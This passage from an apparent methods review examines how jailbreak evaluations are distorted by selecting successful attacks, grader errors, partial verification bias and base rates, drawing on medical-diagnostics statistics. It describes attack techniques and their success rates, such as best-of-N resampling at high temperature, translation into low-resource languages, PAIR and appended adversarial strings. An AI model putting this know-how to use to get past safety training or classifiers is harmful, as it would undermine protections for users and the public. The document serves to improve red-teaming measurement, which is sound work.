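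Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 to see how much the decoding settings mattered. They used the same 100 requests and 49 settings, added two higher temperatures, and drew 49 responses for each combination. On the 13B model, one-shot success stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while best-of-49 success rose steadily as the sampling became more random. On the 7B model, one-shot success also rose, more noticeably than on the 13B model.

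The distribution of p, the chance that a single try succeeds, explains this. With little randomness, many requests had almost no chance of succeeding. More randomness lowered p for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, so the average hardly changed. Even a small p matters over 49 tries.

Two extreme cases show the connection with regression to the mean. Suppose one-shot success is 20%. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do, best-of-49 success is also 20%, and every request kept after one success succeeds again on a rerun. If each of the 100 requests has a 20% chance on every attempt, best-of-49 success is nearly 100%, but a kept request has a 20% chance of succeeding again. The more success depends on chance, the further best-of-49 success rises above one-shot success, and the further the rerun success rate of kept requests falls below 100%.

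Resampling plain requests can rival purpose-built attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on these requests and less than 60% for most of the others, though with a different grader. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar jump on Llama 2 7B without raising the temperature. The ASR for plain requests rose from 0% in a single run to 50% over 100 runs of each request (about 42% by an informal manual check). More tries also give a grader more chances to wrongly count a response as a success, so not all of the increase is real.

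Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how the chance of success varies across 159 harmful requests, with 10,000 tries per request. Each try used a newly generated prompt, so p here is the success probability of a request, not of one fixed prompt. They fitted a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1 using two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b), and E[p²] / E[p] is (a + 1) / (a + b + 1).

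The next table applies these two formulas to four of their twelve combinations of attack, model and grader, all of which passed a test of how well the curve fits. The last column gives the success rates they measured.

| Attack | Target model | Success on one try | Success on a fresh try after one success | Requests broken within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 73% | 75% |
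| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 34% | 100% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 39% | 93% |
| Text augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 11% | 98% |

ADV-LLM, which generates strings to append to a request, tends to succeed either fairly often or almost never on a given request. One success is therefore good evidence that the next try will succeed too, but for a quarter of the requests, all 1,000 tries fail. Text augmentation, which scrambles and recapitalizes letters, has a lower success rate on a single try and a much lower one after a success, but by the fifteenth try it has succeeded at least once on more requests than ADV-LLM. The rates in the fourth column are probably too low for a tester who reruns the same prompt, because prompts for the same request also differ in how well they work, which adds to the variation in p.

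How much requests vary in their chance of success depends heavily on the model. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked open models with randomly perturbed requests. The fitted curves imply that a request one standard deviation easier than the median is about 1.7 times as likely to succeed as the median request on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 5.8 times as likely on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single correction factor for old successes would therefore be wrong for most models. Biroli's estimates also depend on the requests that never succeeded, which the fit treats as having a low, unknown chance of success. An archive of successes would not contain those requests.

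### Demanding ten harmful verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues argue that published attack success rates (ASRs) are "systematically inflated" because a prompt counts as a jailbreak after a single harmful verdict. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard 3 as graders. After an attack had found its prompts, they counted a prompt as successful only if all of k further verdicts were harmful. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in each of 11 combinations of attack, model and grader. PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%.

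This drop came from randomness in the grader. With the grader's temperature set to 0, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same ASR as requiring one, in every combination. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the ten-verdict ASR of the attack Crescendo from 86% to 32%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that testers should fix and report the grader's temperature, but weaker evidence that target models stop complying when someone resends a prompt. The reruns in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* measured that directly.

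At least part of the 12 to 24 points comes from the stricter requirement of several harmful verdicts in a row, so not all of it is inflation. If an answer has probability q of getting a harmful verdict, it has probability q^k of getting k in a row, which is lower for any q between 0 and 1. If every answer has q = 0.98, the one-verdict ASR will be about 98% and the ten-verdict ASR about 82%, even though 98% accurately estimates how often a single verdict is harmful. The paper derives the same formula, E[p^k], in an appendix.

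To demonstrate inflation, a tester would have to compare the success rate at selection with the rate on a single fresh trial. PAIR's 96% comes from grading after the search, so selection could have added at most four points in that case.

Monteuuis and colleagues also applied the stricter rule during the search, accepting a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. This raised the ten-verdict ASR by 12 to 30 points compared with accepting a prompt after one. A search can continue after rejecting an unreliable prompt, unlike selection from a fixed collection, so a stricter rule doesn't have to remove the harmful request from the test. However, the search takes more queries, and the resulting prompts are still unusually reliable.

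The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The results section describes an evaluation set of ten prompts, but an appendix calculates confidence intervals as if there were 1,000. With ten prompts and the study's five repeats of each attack, a drop of 12 to 24 points would mean that only 6 to 12 of 50 outcomes changed.

### Rerunning the undefended model

To measure the real baseline, the tester reruns the kept prompts on the undefended model with fresh samples. The tester then runs them the same number of times with the defense in place and compares the two success rates. The original successes would give a misleading baseline of 100%, because they determined which prompts were kept.

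If r is the undefended success rate on the rerun and d is the defense's true relative reduction on the kept prompts, a tester who compares with 100% will calculate a reduction of 1 − r × (1 − d). In the worked example, r is 50%:

| True reduction on the kept prompts | Reduction calculated from 100% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 95% |

The defenses stay in the same order, but weak ones gain the most, and the differences between defenses shrink by half. Using the undefended rerun as the baseline gives correct reductions, apart from random noise. For 180 prompts run once each, the noise in the baseline has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and repeated runs reduce it.

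This takes little extra work, since the tester only has to rerun the prompts that passed the filter. Both arms should use the same grader and settings. They should also run at about the same time, because the provider of a commercial model may change it without notice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of archived GCG attacks on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after their release, probably because of safety patches. Someone who tested a defense on those attacks in June 2024 and compared the result with the older success rate would have wrongly credited the defense with that drop.

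Repeating the whole search for attacks adds randomness that rerunning the same prompts does not. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, two searches against the same undefended model produced results with a correlation of only 0.62.

If a filter reads only the prompt and always gives the same verdict on the same text, the tester can count the prompts it blocks without running the target model again. When prompts were kept after a single success, the share blocked also correctly estimates the fraction by which the filter lowers one-shot ASR over the whole collection, because each prompt's chance of being kept is proportional to its p.

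*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) tested a prompt evaluator on a set of this kind. Of 795,000 randomly altered prompts, 26,946 had succeeded once against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers sampled 1,000 of these, along with 1,000 failures. Regression to the mean would distort a test that sent the successful prompts to Llama again and credited the defense with every refusal, but it would not distort the evaluator's block rate on those prompts.

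For such a filter, the rerun comparison can be less representative than the block count. If the filter blocks all the reliable prompts in the worked example and none of the unreliable ones, it blocks 90 of the 180 kept prompts and halves the ASR of the full collection, from 18% to 9%. On a rerun of the kept prompts, however, successes fall from 90 to 9, a 90% reduction. Reliable prompts are more likely to be kept and then succeed more often on the rerun, so the comparison counts their reliability twice. The undefended control prevents a useless defense from looking useful, but it doesn't make the kept prompts typical of all attempts.

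### An attacker who needs only one success

If an attacker can retry easily and needs only one harmful answer, a prompt with p = 0.1 is a serious threat, and a tester who discards it as unreliable will underestimate the danger. This is a good reason to report both the per-run success rate and the success rate within a stated number of tries. In the worked example, 18% of single runs succeed, but an attacker with ten tries per prompt gets at least one success from 69% of the prompts.

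The two measures can differ widely for the same defense. Suppose a defense halves an attack's chance of success on each run, from 0.1 to 0.05, and its effect is independent from run to run. The per-run reduction is 50% however many tries the attacker gets. But the attacker's chance of at least one success falls only from 65% to 40% within ten tries, and it stays above 99% within 100 tries. A filter that always blocks the same text holds up better against this attacker, who would have to change the prompt to get past it.

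Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal budgets and plotting success against the number of tries. In one of their tests on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for DeepInception. After they gave DeepInception five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. They made both changes at once, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

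Some attackers need an attack that works reliably. If the provider closes an attacker's account after a few suspicious messages, an attack that works 1% of the time is of little use, and a harmful task with several steps may require the model to comply at every step. In those cases, a measure based on consecutive successes, like that of Monteuuis and colleagues, can be more informative than measuring success on a single attempt or on at least one of many.

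Testers still need to rerun attacks without the defense when each attack gets many tries, because a request or prompt can succeed by luck in one set of tries and fail in the next. In the worked example, 686 prompts succeeded at least once in ten runs, but only about 70% of them would do so in another ten. A defense that did nothing would therefore seem to stop about 30% of them, even if the test gave the attacker all ten tries again.

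## How grader mistakes enter the filtered set

The last two sections assumed that the grader is always right. Real graders mark some failed attempts as successes, and these enter the filtered set. Graders also miss some successes, which the filter discards. When few attempts succeed, even a grader that seldom makes mistakes can produce a filtered set of mostly failed attempts.

### How many marked successes are real

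A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. Let a be the share of all responses that are real successes. Then a share TPR × a of the responses are real successes that the grader catches, and a share FPR × (1 − a) are failures that it wrongly marks. Adding them gives:

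observed success rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Precision is the share of marked successes that are real:

precision = TPR × a / (TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a))

Suppose a tester collects 10,000 responses from an undefended model, and 1% of them are real successes. The grader has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It marks 90 of the 100 real successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures as successful, so the filtered set contains 288 attempts, 69% of which actually failed. False positives make up most of the set, despite the low false positive rate, because there are 99 failures for every real success.

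The same grader does much better when more attacks work:

| True success rate | Observed success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |

The observed rate can hardly fall below 2%, because the grader would mark 2% of responses as successful attacks even if the model never complied. If a developer reduced the true rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the observed rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%.

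A false positive rate (FPR) of 2% is realistic. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their grader with human labels on 600 examples. The grader agreed with the humans on 89.0% of the examples, had an FPR of 2.3%, and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These figures imply that about 41% of the examples were real successes and that the grader's precision was about 96%. If only 1% of responses were real successes, the same error rates would give a precision of 25%. A precision measured on a validation set therefore doesn't apply to a filtered set drawn from a population with a different success rate.

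False successes should have little effect on the leaderboard, because it counts a jailbreak as "universal" only if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one area of misuse. Missed successes are a bigger concern for the leaderboard, because they may cause it to undercount universal jailbreaks. If the error rates were the same for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score above 75%.

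### Graders compared with human labels

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four graders on the same 596 responses from the HarmBench classifier's validation set. Three people had labeled each response, and Gao used the majority label. One grader was the HarmBench classifier itself, which was trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt. The last column below, calculated from Gao's results, gives the success rate each grader would have reported. The rate was 45% according to the human labels.

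| Grader | Real successes caught | Precision | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

Gao did not tune the prompt for the general-purpose models, so its wording may explain part of their poor results. Filtering with these models would give a small set with few false successes but also few of the real ones.

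Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the grader's precision. By the formulas above, the product is TPR × a, which excludes the false successes but doesn't restore the missed ones. For the HarmBench classifier, the product is 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it is 8%, which is no improvement. The section on study designs covers a correction for both kinds of error, which also needs the TPR and FPR.

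Precision also has to be measured on the same kind of data as the attack success rate. The HarmBench classifier wrongly marked about 16% of the failures in Gao's test as successes. With that false positive rate and a true success rate of 1%, its precision would be about 6%, not 84%.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, shows that a grader can have fairly high accuracy but low precision. Mu ran six graders on two sets of human-labeled responses. JailbreakQR includes refusals, and about half of its responses are at least partial successes. JailMeter-Eva leaves out refusals and has 73 successes among 330 responses. On JailMeter-Eva, the grader from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but its precision was only 64.7%. It caught about 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly marked about 30 other responses as successes.

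The best grader on both sets was JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. Mu cautions that each set comes from a paper that also proposed one of the graders, and JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same paper.

A single grader's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on each of two models, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the grader catches 76% of successes and wrongly marks 16% of failures as successes, so it reports an ASR of 46%. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, so it reports an ASR of 60%. The gap comes entirely from the grader's mistakes, but it looks like a difference in safety.

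Claude 2.1 gave safe answers in an unusual way, and two kinds of grader often mistook them for harmful ones, though the same graders rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may make the target model produce irrelevant text, which graders sometimes mark as harmful. A defense can also change the style of a model's answers, so a grader may have different error rates on the defended and undefended runs of the same attacks.

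### What false successes do to a defense's score

With an imperfect grader, a gate's block rate on the filtered set is a weighted average:

measured block rate = precision × block rate on real successes + (1 − precision) × block rate on false successes

Whether this is too high or too low depends on how the gate treats the false successes. For example, we could test an input guard and an output filter on the 288 marked attempts from the worked example.

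| | Input guard | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes blocked (of 90) | 54 | 81 |
| False successes blocked (of 198) | 188 | 10 |
| Block rate on the filtered set | 84% | 32% |
| Block rate on real successes | 60% | 90% |

The input guard looks far better than the output filter, even though it lets through 36 working attacks and the output filter lets through only 9. A perfect grader would have ranked the output filter higher.

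The pattern is plausible because false successes are failed attacks, and some input guards block many failed attacks, as Guard 1 did earlier. An output filter correctly lets the harmless answer through, but the tester counts this as a missed jailbreak. Output filters that are better at recognizing harmless answers therefore have more false successes counted against them.

The tester can remove the false successes by having people label the 288 marked responses, which is much less work than labeling all 10,000. But this doesn't recover the ten real successes that the grader missed, which matter if the gate treats them differently from the others. For example, a harmful answer written in code might get past both the grader and the output filter, so the filter's true block rate would be below 90%. Some graders also refuse to judge very harmful text, which loses more of the successful attacks,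 as explained two sections below.

Running the attacks again doesn't reliably expose false successes either. If the grader's mistakes are random, it will mark only about 4 of the 198 false successes as successes again on a second run, and the drop will look like ordinary regression to the mean. But if the grader always misreads a certain kind of answer, and the model gives that kind of answer every time, the attempt will look like an unusually reliable jailbreak. The rule of Monteuuis and colleagues, which requires ten harmful verdicts in a row, would remove the random mistakes and keep the systematic ones.

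### More tries produce more false successes

Suppose that an attack keeps trying until the grader reports a success, but no answer to the request is ever harmful. If the grader wrongly marks each answer with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that it marks at least one of K answers has the same form as best-of-many success, with f in place of p:

1 − (1 − f)^K

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with an f of 1% and 50 tries, where the grader would count 39.5% of requests as broken although the model never complied. With an f of 2%, as in the worked example, it would count 64%. Real mistakes are not fully independent, because a grader tends to misread the same kinds of answer repeatedly. The share of requests wrongly counted as broken may then grow more slowly, because false successes recur on some requests and never appear on others.

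Grader mistakes most affect the requests that the model resists best. If a request succeeds on 30% of tries, about 95% of the first answers that the worked example's grader marks as successful will be real successes. If the model never complies with a request, the search continues until the grader wrongly marks an answer as successful or the budget runs out, so any answer that enters the archive is a false success. A larger budget therefore adds entries for requests that the model handled correctly every time.

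Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack, discussed in the introduction, shows how bad a simple grader can be. The attack translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three models, and translated the answers back into English. Each request had four chances on each model. The keyword grader counted a request as a success if at least one of the four answers contained no listed refusal phrase. It reported 144 successes among the 150 request-model pairs (96.0%). A trained classifier reported 94. Qwen3-30B, using the StrongREJECT rubric, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, reported 4 (2.7%).

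The team then read 50 answers from the model Vicuna, one per request. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request into English. For example, when it was asked in another language to write a letter with false accusations to someone's employer, it returned a garbled English version of that instruction. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone write the letter.

If the rubric grader is right, at least 140 of the 144 successes found by keyword matching are false. An input guard that can't read Zulu would score badly on an archive of these attacks, even though hardly any of the attacks it missed had worked.

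The rubric grader isn't a gold standard, since nobody has checked the Qwen3 version against human labels. It also wasn't always the strictest grader. For the DeepInception attack, it counted 56 successes in 150, while the trained classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between graders doesn't show which one is wrong, but for the translation attack, the answers provide evidence of which one is.

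*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the StrongREJECT rubric, found that existing graders greatly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judgments. One reason, according to the paper, is that jailbreaks that get around a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. The model stops refusing, but its answer may be of little use, and a grader that mainly looks for refusals will still count it as a success.

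### When the grader is also the defense

Suppose the tester uses the grader from the worked example as an output filter and runs it on the stored answers. If it gives the same verdicts as before, it blocks all 288 and scores 100%. But it stops only 90% of the real successes, because it misses the same ten as before, and these don't lower the score because they aren't in the filtered set. Any grader that repeats its verdicts would get a perfect score on this test, however bad it was. A grader that marked every answer longer than 300 words as a jailbreak would also block every attempt in its own filtered set.

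*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied defenses meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a bomb. The paper used human judges because an automated grader reused as a filter would be "a perfect defense by construction". Benchmarks at the time had no rule against this reuse, which the paper compared to training on the test set.

One alternative is to give the people who build the defense limited access to the grader, or none. Wang and colleagues decided against this because they didn't know how best to limit and track that access. They also worried that a defense might learn to imitate the grader, which doesn't necessarily match human judgment. But they acknowledge that human judging is expensive and hard to reproduce.

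They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained accurate, specific information that the user had not supplied, and enough of it to build a lethal device. In a public challenge against their own classifier defense, participants found six viable attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, a success rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, the grader in the worked example would have marked as successful about 60 failed attempts and five of the six real successes.

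The study used human judges but still needed automated filters to choose which answers they would read. The team discarded refusals, answers the defense had already flagged, and answers with very few or very many alarming words. Those with very many were often repetitive or invented. People then judged a random sample of the rest. This process can miss real successes, so the team reports some of its attack success rates as lower bounds.

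The team also used their own classifier as a filter in one experiment. When attacking other classifiers with PAIR, they continued each search until the classifier under attack labeled the exchange safe and their own labeled it unsafe. The resulting attacks could therefore reveal failures only in the other classifiers. The team notes that this method could miss harmful answers that both classifiers labeled safe. They attacked their own classifier separately and graded the most suspicious answers by hand.

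A weaker version of the problem arises when the grader and the defense are different models with similar weaknesses, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. The defense then tends to block the attacks that the grader marked as successful and to miss the ones that the grader missed. Because the filtered set leaves out the attacks the grader missed, it makes the defense look better than it is.

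### People who see only the marked successes

False successes can dominate a filtered set, so it makes sense to have people check the responses that a grader marks as successful. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. A fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader scored each response from 0 to 1, and people labeled only those that scored above 0.5.

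People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 labeled responses harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%). The March 2026 version of the paper swaps the two percentages. The counts are more believable because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises.

StrongREJECT's precision on these responses was therefore 22%. Even a good grader can have precision this low when few responses are harmful. If 1% of all responses were harmful and the grader caught 90% of them, a false positive rate of 3.3% would produce that precision. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 tries per request, so the grader has many chances to be wrong.

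The human labelers used a fairly lenient standard for counting an attack as successful. They treated partial compliance as harmful, and they judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work. Under a standard like that of Wang and colleagues, even fewer of the marked responses would have counted as harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues then used the labels to test four other graders: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They balanced the data so that each pair of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, which left 2,746 responses. Random guessing would therefore be 50% accurate. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

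Changing a grader's score threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't help much. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The paper concludes that graders used in adversarial safety evaluations perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip".

The result applies to an unusual set of answers. StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless answer in the set as harmful, and the set contains few of the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. Suppose a grader judges 10,000 responses, of which 9,000 are plain refusals and the other 1,000 are ones StrongREJECT has marked as harmful. If the grader is right on every refusal and on half of the marked responses, it is 95% accurate overall and 50% accurate on the marked ones. Only the second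 figure resembles what Schwinn and colleagues measured.

### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. It can arise when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive examination that shows whether the test was right. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008) gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so researchers learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

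In the worked example, the grader corresponds to the blood test and a human label to the biopsy:

| | Grader marks as success | Grader marks as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 90 | 10 |
| Real failure | 198 | 9,702 |
| Do people label it? | Yes | No |

People who label only the first column can calculate the precision, 90 out of 288. They would also need the 10 from the second column to calculate the TPR, and the 9,702 to calculate the FPR. Accuracy over all responses also depends on both columns.

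Even a low rate of missed successes can matter a great deal because the second column is so large. If 1% of its 9,712 responses were real successes, the grader would have missed 97, more than the 90 it caught. Its TPR would be 48% instead of 90%, but the 288 labels would be the same.

Leaving out the unverified cases makes measured sensitivity (the medical name for the TPR) too high and measured specificity (1 − FPR) too low, as both *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) explain. If nobody checks any of the negatives, measured sensitivity is 100% and measured specificity is 0%. This mistake used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

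Verifying some of the negatives makes it possible to estimate how many cases a test missed. In a study of lung scans for blood clots described in the radiology review, 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive examination. However, the 2008 paper finds that standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. Jailbreak testers may face the same difficulty, because a small sample of unmarked responses will often contain no missed successes. Li and colleagues found none in their 100 randomly chosen responses, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

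Schwinn and colleagues' design goes beyond the medical example because it also evaluates four graders that did not select the set. For StrongREJECT, which did, the design is ordinary partial verification, since people checked only its positives. For the other four, the set resembles a group of patients already called positive by a different test. Their measured accuracy shows how well they would work as a second opinion after StrongREJECT, not how well they work alone.

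### The budget argument and what survives

Schwinn and colleagues labeled only the marked responses for a practical reason. Most attack attempts fail, often with an obvious refusal, and best-of-N produces an enormous number of failures. Labeling these would have used up the budget on answers that the grader and the human labelers would nearly always agree were harmless.

This is a good argument if the aim is to estimate precision or collect difficult cases for improving graders. With a fixed budget, labeling marked responses finds far more of both real and false successes than labeling responses at random. The argument is weaker as a reason to label no negatives. Labeling a random sample of 300 negatives would have added less than 5% to the work, and if none had been harmful, the team could have concluded that the rate of missed successes was probably below 1%. The paper also needed such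 a sample to support its general statement about grader accuracy.

Most of the responses that StrongREJECT marked as successes were false positives. This finding still holds because it depends only on the marked responses, though it applies to these attacks and models in the proportions the team labeled. A set filtered with this grader could therefore consist largely of attacks that never worked.

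The precision-corrected success rates are mostly still usable too. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, best-of-N had the highest ASR before the team multiplied by precision and the lowest afterward. Comparing attacks by their corrected rates is fair if the grader misses about the same share of real successes for every attack, which can't be confirmed from the data. The corrected rates are also likely to be somewhat low, because multiplying by precision doesn't add back the successes the grader missed.

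ASR is measured here per request, while precision is measured per answer. If a request has several marked answers, the chance that at least one is real is higher than the precision for a single answer. With a precision of 22% and independent mistakes, that chance is 22% for one marked answer, 70% for five and 91% for ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several marked answers per request instead of stopping at the first, which makes it more certain that the request is really broken. Each answer that goes into an archive still needs its own check.

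Their evidence that adding more graders doesn't solve the problem also holds for marked responses. The graders often made the same mistakes. On responses that all the other graders had misjudged, three of the graders were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% on all the balanced data. Some of these responses may have wrong human labels, which would make every grader look wrong. But a tester who runs another of these graders over a StrongREJECT archive to clean it up should expect little improvement.

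The data leave out nearly all the easy cases, so they don't support the general claim that graders are close to useless in adversarial evaluations. In Mu's results on JailbreakQR, a broader set, the HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate, but it did little better than chance or worse on the examples from Schwinn and colleagues. The two studies used different attacks and models, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

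The paper's weakest conclusion is that optimizing an attack prompt doesn't make answers more harmful. The evidence is that the share of labeled responses that people called harmful stayed roughly flat from the early steps to the late ones. But the filter could keep that share flat even if the attack was improving. Suppose StrongREJECT marks 1% of responses at the start and 50% at the end, and 22% of the marked responses are harmful each time. The share of all responses that are harmful would then rise from 0.2% to 11%, while the share among labeled responses would stay at 22%. In an appendix, the team acknowledges that the filter probably removed many refusals and that this explains why harmfulness was already high at the start and didn't increase.

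The paper also offers a benchmark, ReliableBench, of the 41 requests on which graders did best. Average accuracy on these is 70%, compared with 57% or 53% on all 100 (the paper gives both figures). Part of the improvement is probably regression to the mean, because the team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy.

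## What filtering hides about how common successful attacks are

A filtered set contains no failed attempts, so it can't show how common successful attacks are. An archive of 1,000 jailbreaks could come from 2,000 attempts or 10 million.

### Three base rates

A base rate is how common an event is in a stated population. For jailbreaks, three base rates matter, and each has its own denominator:

- The attempt rate is the share of all requests to a system that are jailbreak attempts.
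- The success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that work.
- The breakable share is the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get answered at least once within a stated budget of tries, time or money.

Multiplying the attempt rate by the success rate per attempt gives the share of all traffic that is working jailbreaks. If 1% of requests are attempts and 1% of attempts work, there are 100 working jailbreaks in every million requests. The breakable share can't be calculated from these two rates, because it counts a request as broken if any of many tries works, so it depends on how many tries the attacker makes. For example, Nguyen and colleagues broke 50% of plain requests within 100 runs per request.

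A red-teaming program that Anthropic ran on one of its Claude models shows how far apart these rates can be. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model guarded by an input classifier and an output classifier. The guarded model gave a harmful answer to 0.5% of a random sample of their prompts. Yet the participants got successful answers to all ten questions, and four of the submitted reports contained a successful answer to even the hardest one. An answer counted as successful if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards, but according to the paper, many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

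For a filtered test in the same paper, Anthropic generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons and dropped those that failed on a model without safety training. On the rest, a safety-trained Claude without classifiers gave a harmful answer 86% of the time, compared with 14% on the red teamers' prompts. The two tests differ in their attacks, questions, grading rules and model version, so the filter may explain only part of the gap. But someone who saw only the 86% could easily conclude that most jailbreak attempts against Claude worked.

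Anthropic's follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compared four versions of the defense by the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries. It defined a serious vulnerability as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Red teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest system and one in 198,000 queries to the newest. The count therefore fell by a factor of 13, but the rate fell by a factor of only 3.7. The change in rate is very uncertain because the newest system had a single vulnerability.

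For the denominator, the team counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, to exclude people who were using their access for other purposes. This filter could also exclude a skilled attacker whom the classifiers seldom blocked.

Filtering also hides how often people try each kind of attack. In the red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for what the paper calls data poisoning. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the dialogues. An archive of the successes would contain many of these attacks because participants tried them so often, and a reader couldn't separate their popularity from their effectiveness.

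### Cases and controls

Case-control studies in medicine have the same limit. To evaluate a diagnostic test, researchers separately recruit people who have the disease (cases) and people who don't (controls). They use the cases to measure how often the test detects the disease and the controls to measure how often it gives a false alarm. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* points out that the investigators usually decide what proportion of the participants are cases, so this proportion doesn't reflect the real risk of disease. For example, in a study with 200 patients and 200 healthy volunteers, half the participants are ill regardless of how common the disease is in the population.

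For the same reason, the design can't directly give the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), acknowledged this limit but used the design to study hearing tests for children starting school, because so few children had the condition.

Many tests of jailbreak detectors have the same structure as a case-control study. *Confidently Wrong* set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a collection of harmless prompts, and measured how many attacks it missed in separate collections. As the paper notes, these miss rates don't depend on how common attacks are, but the risk to a deployed system does. A filtered set provides less information than a case-control study because it contains only cases, so the tester needs a second set of harmless requests to estimate a false-positive rate.

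Researchers can estimate absolute risks if they draw both cases and controls from a group of known size, according to *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*. In jailbreak testing, that group could be the full list of attempts. Testers who know its size can calculate the success rate per attempt, but not how often people attempt attacks in live traffic, because the testers chose how many attacks to send.

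Case-control studies also tend to make a test look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients are often "the sickest of the sick" and the controls unusually healthy, which makes them easy to tell apart. Doctors call this spectrum bias. A jailbreak evaluation that compares fully successful attacks with everyday requests has a similar problem, because it leaves out failed attacks and harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic gases.

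### From the test set to live traffic

Political scientists who study wars have a standard way to correct for samples in which wars are overrepresented. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) describe a dataset with 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. They recommend collecting data on all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then using the true share of wars to correct the results.

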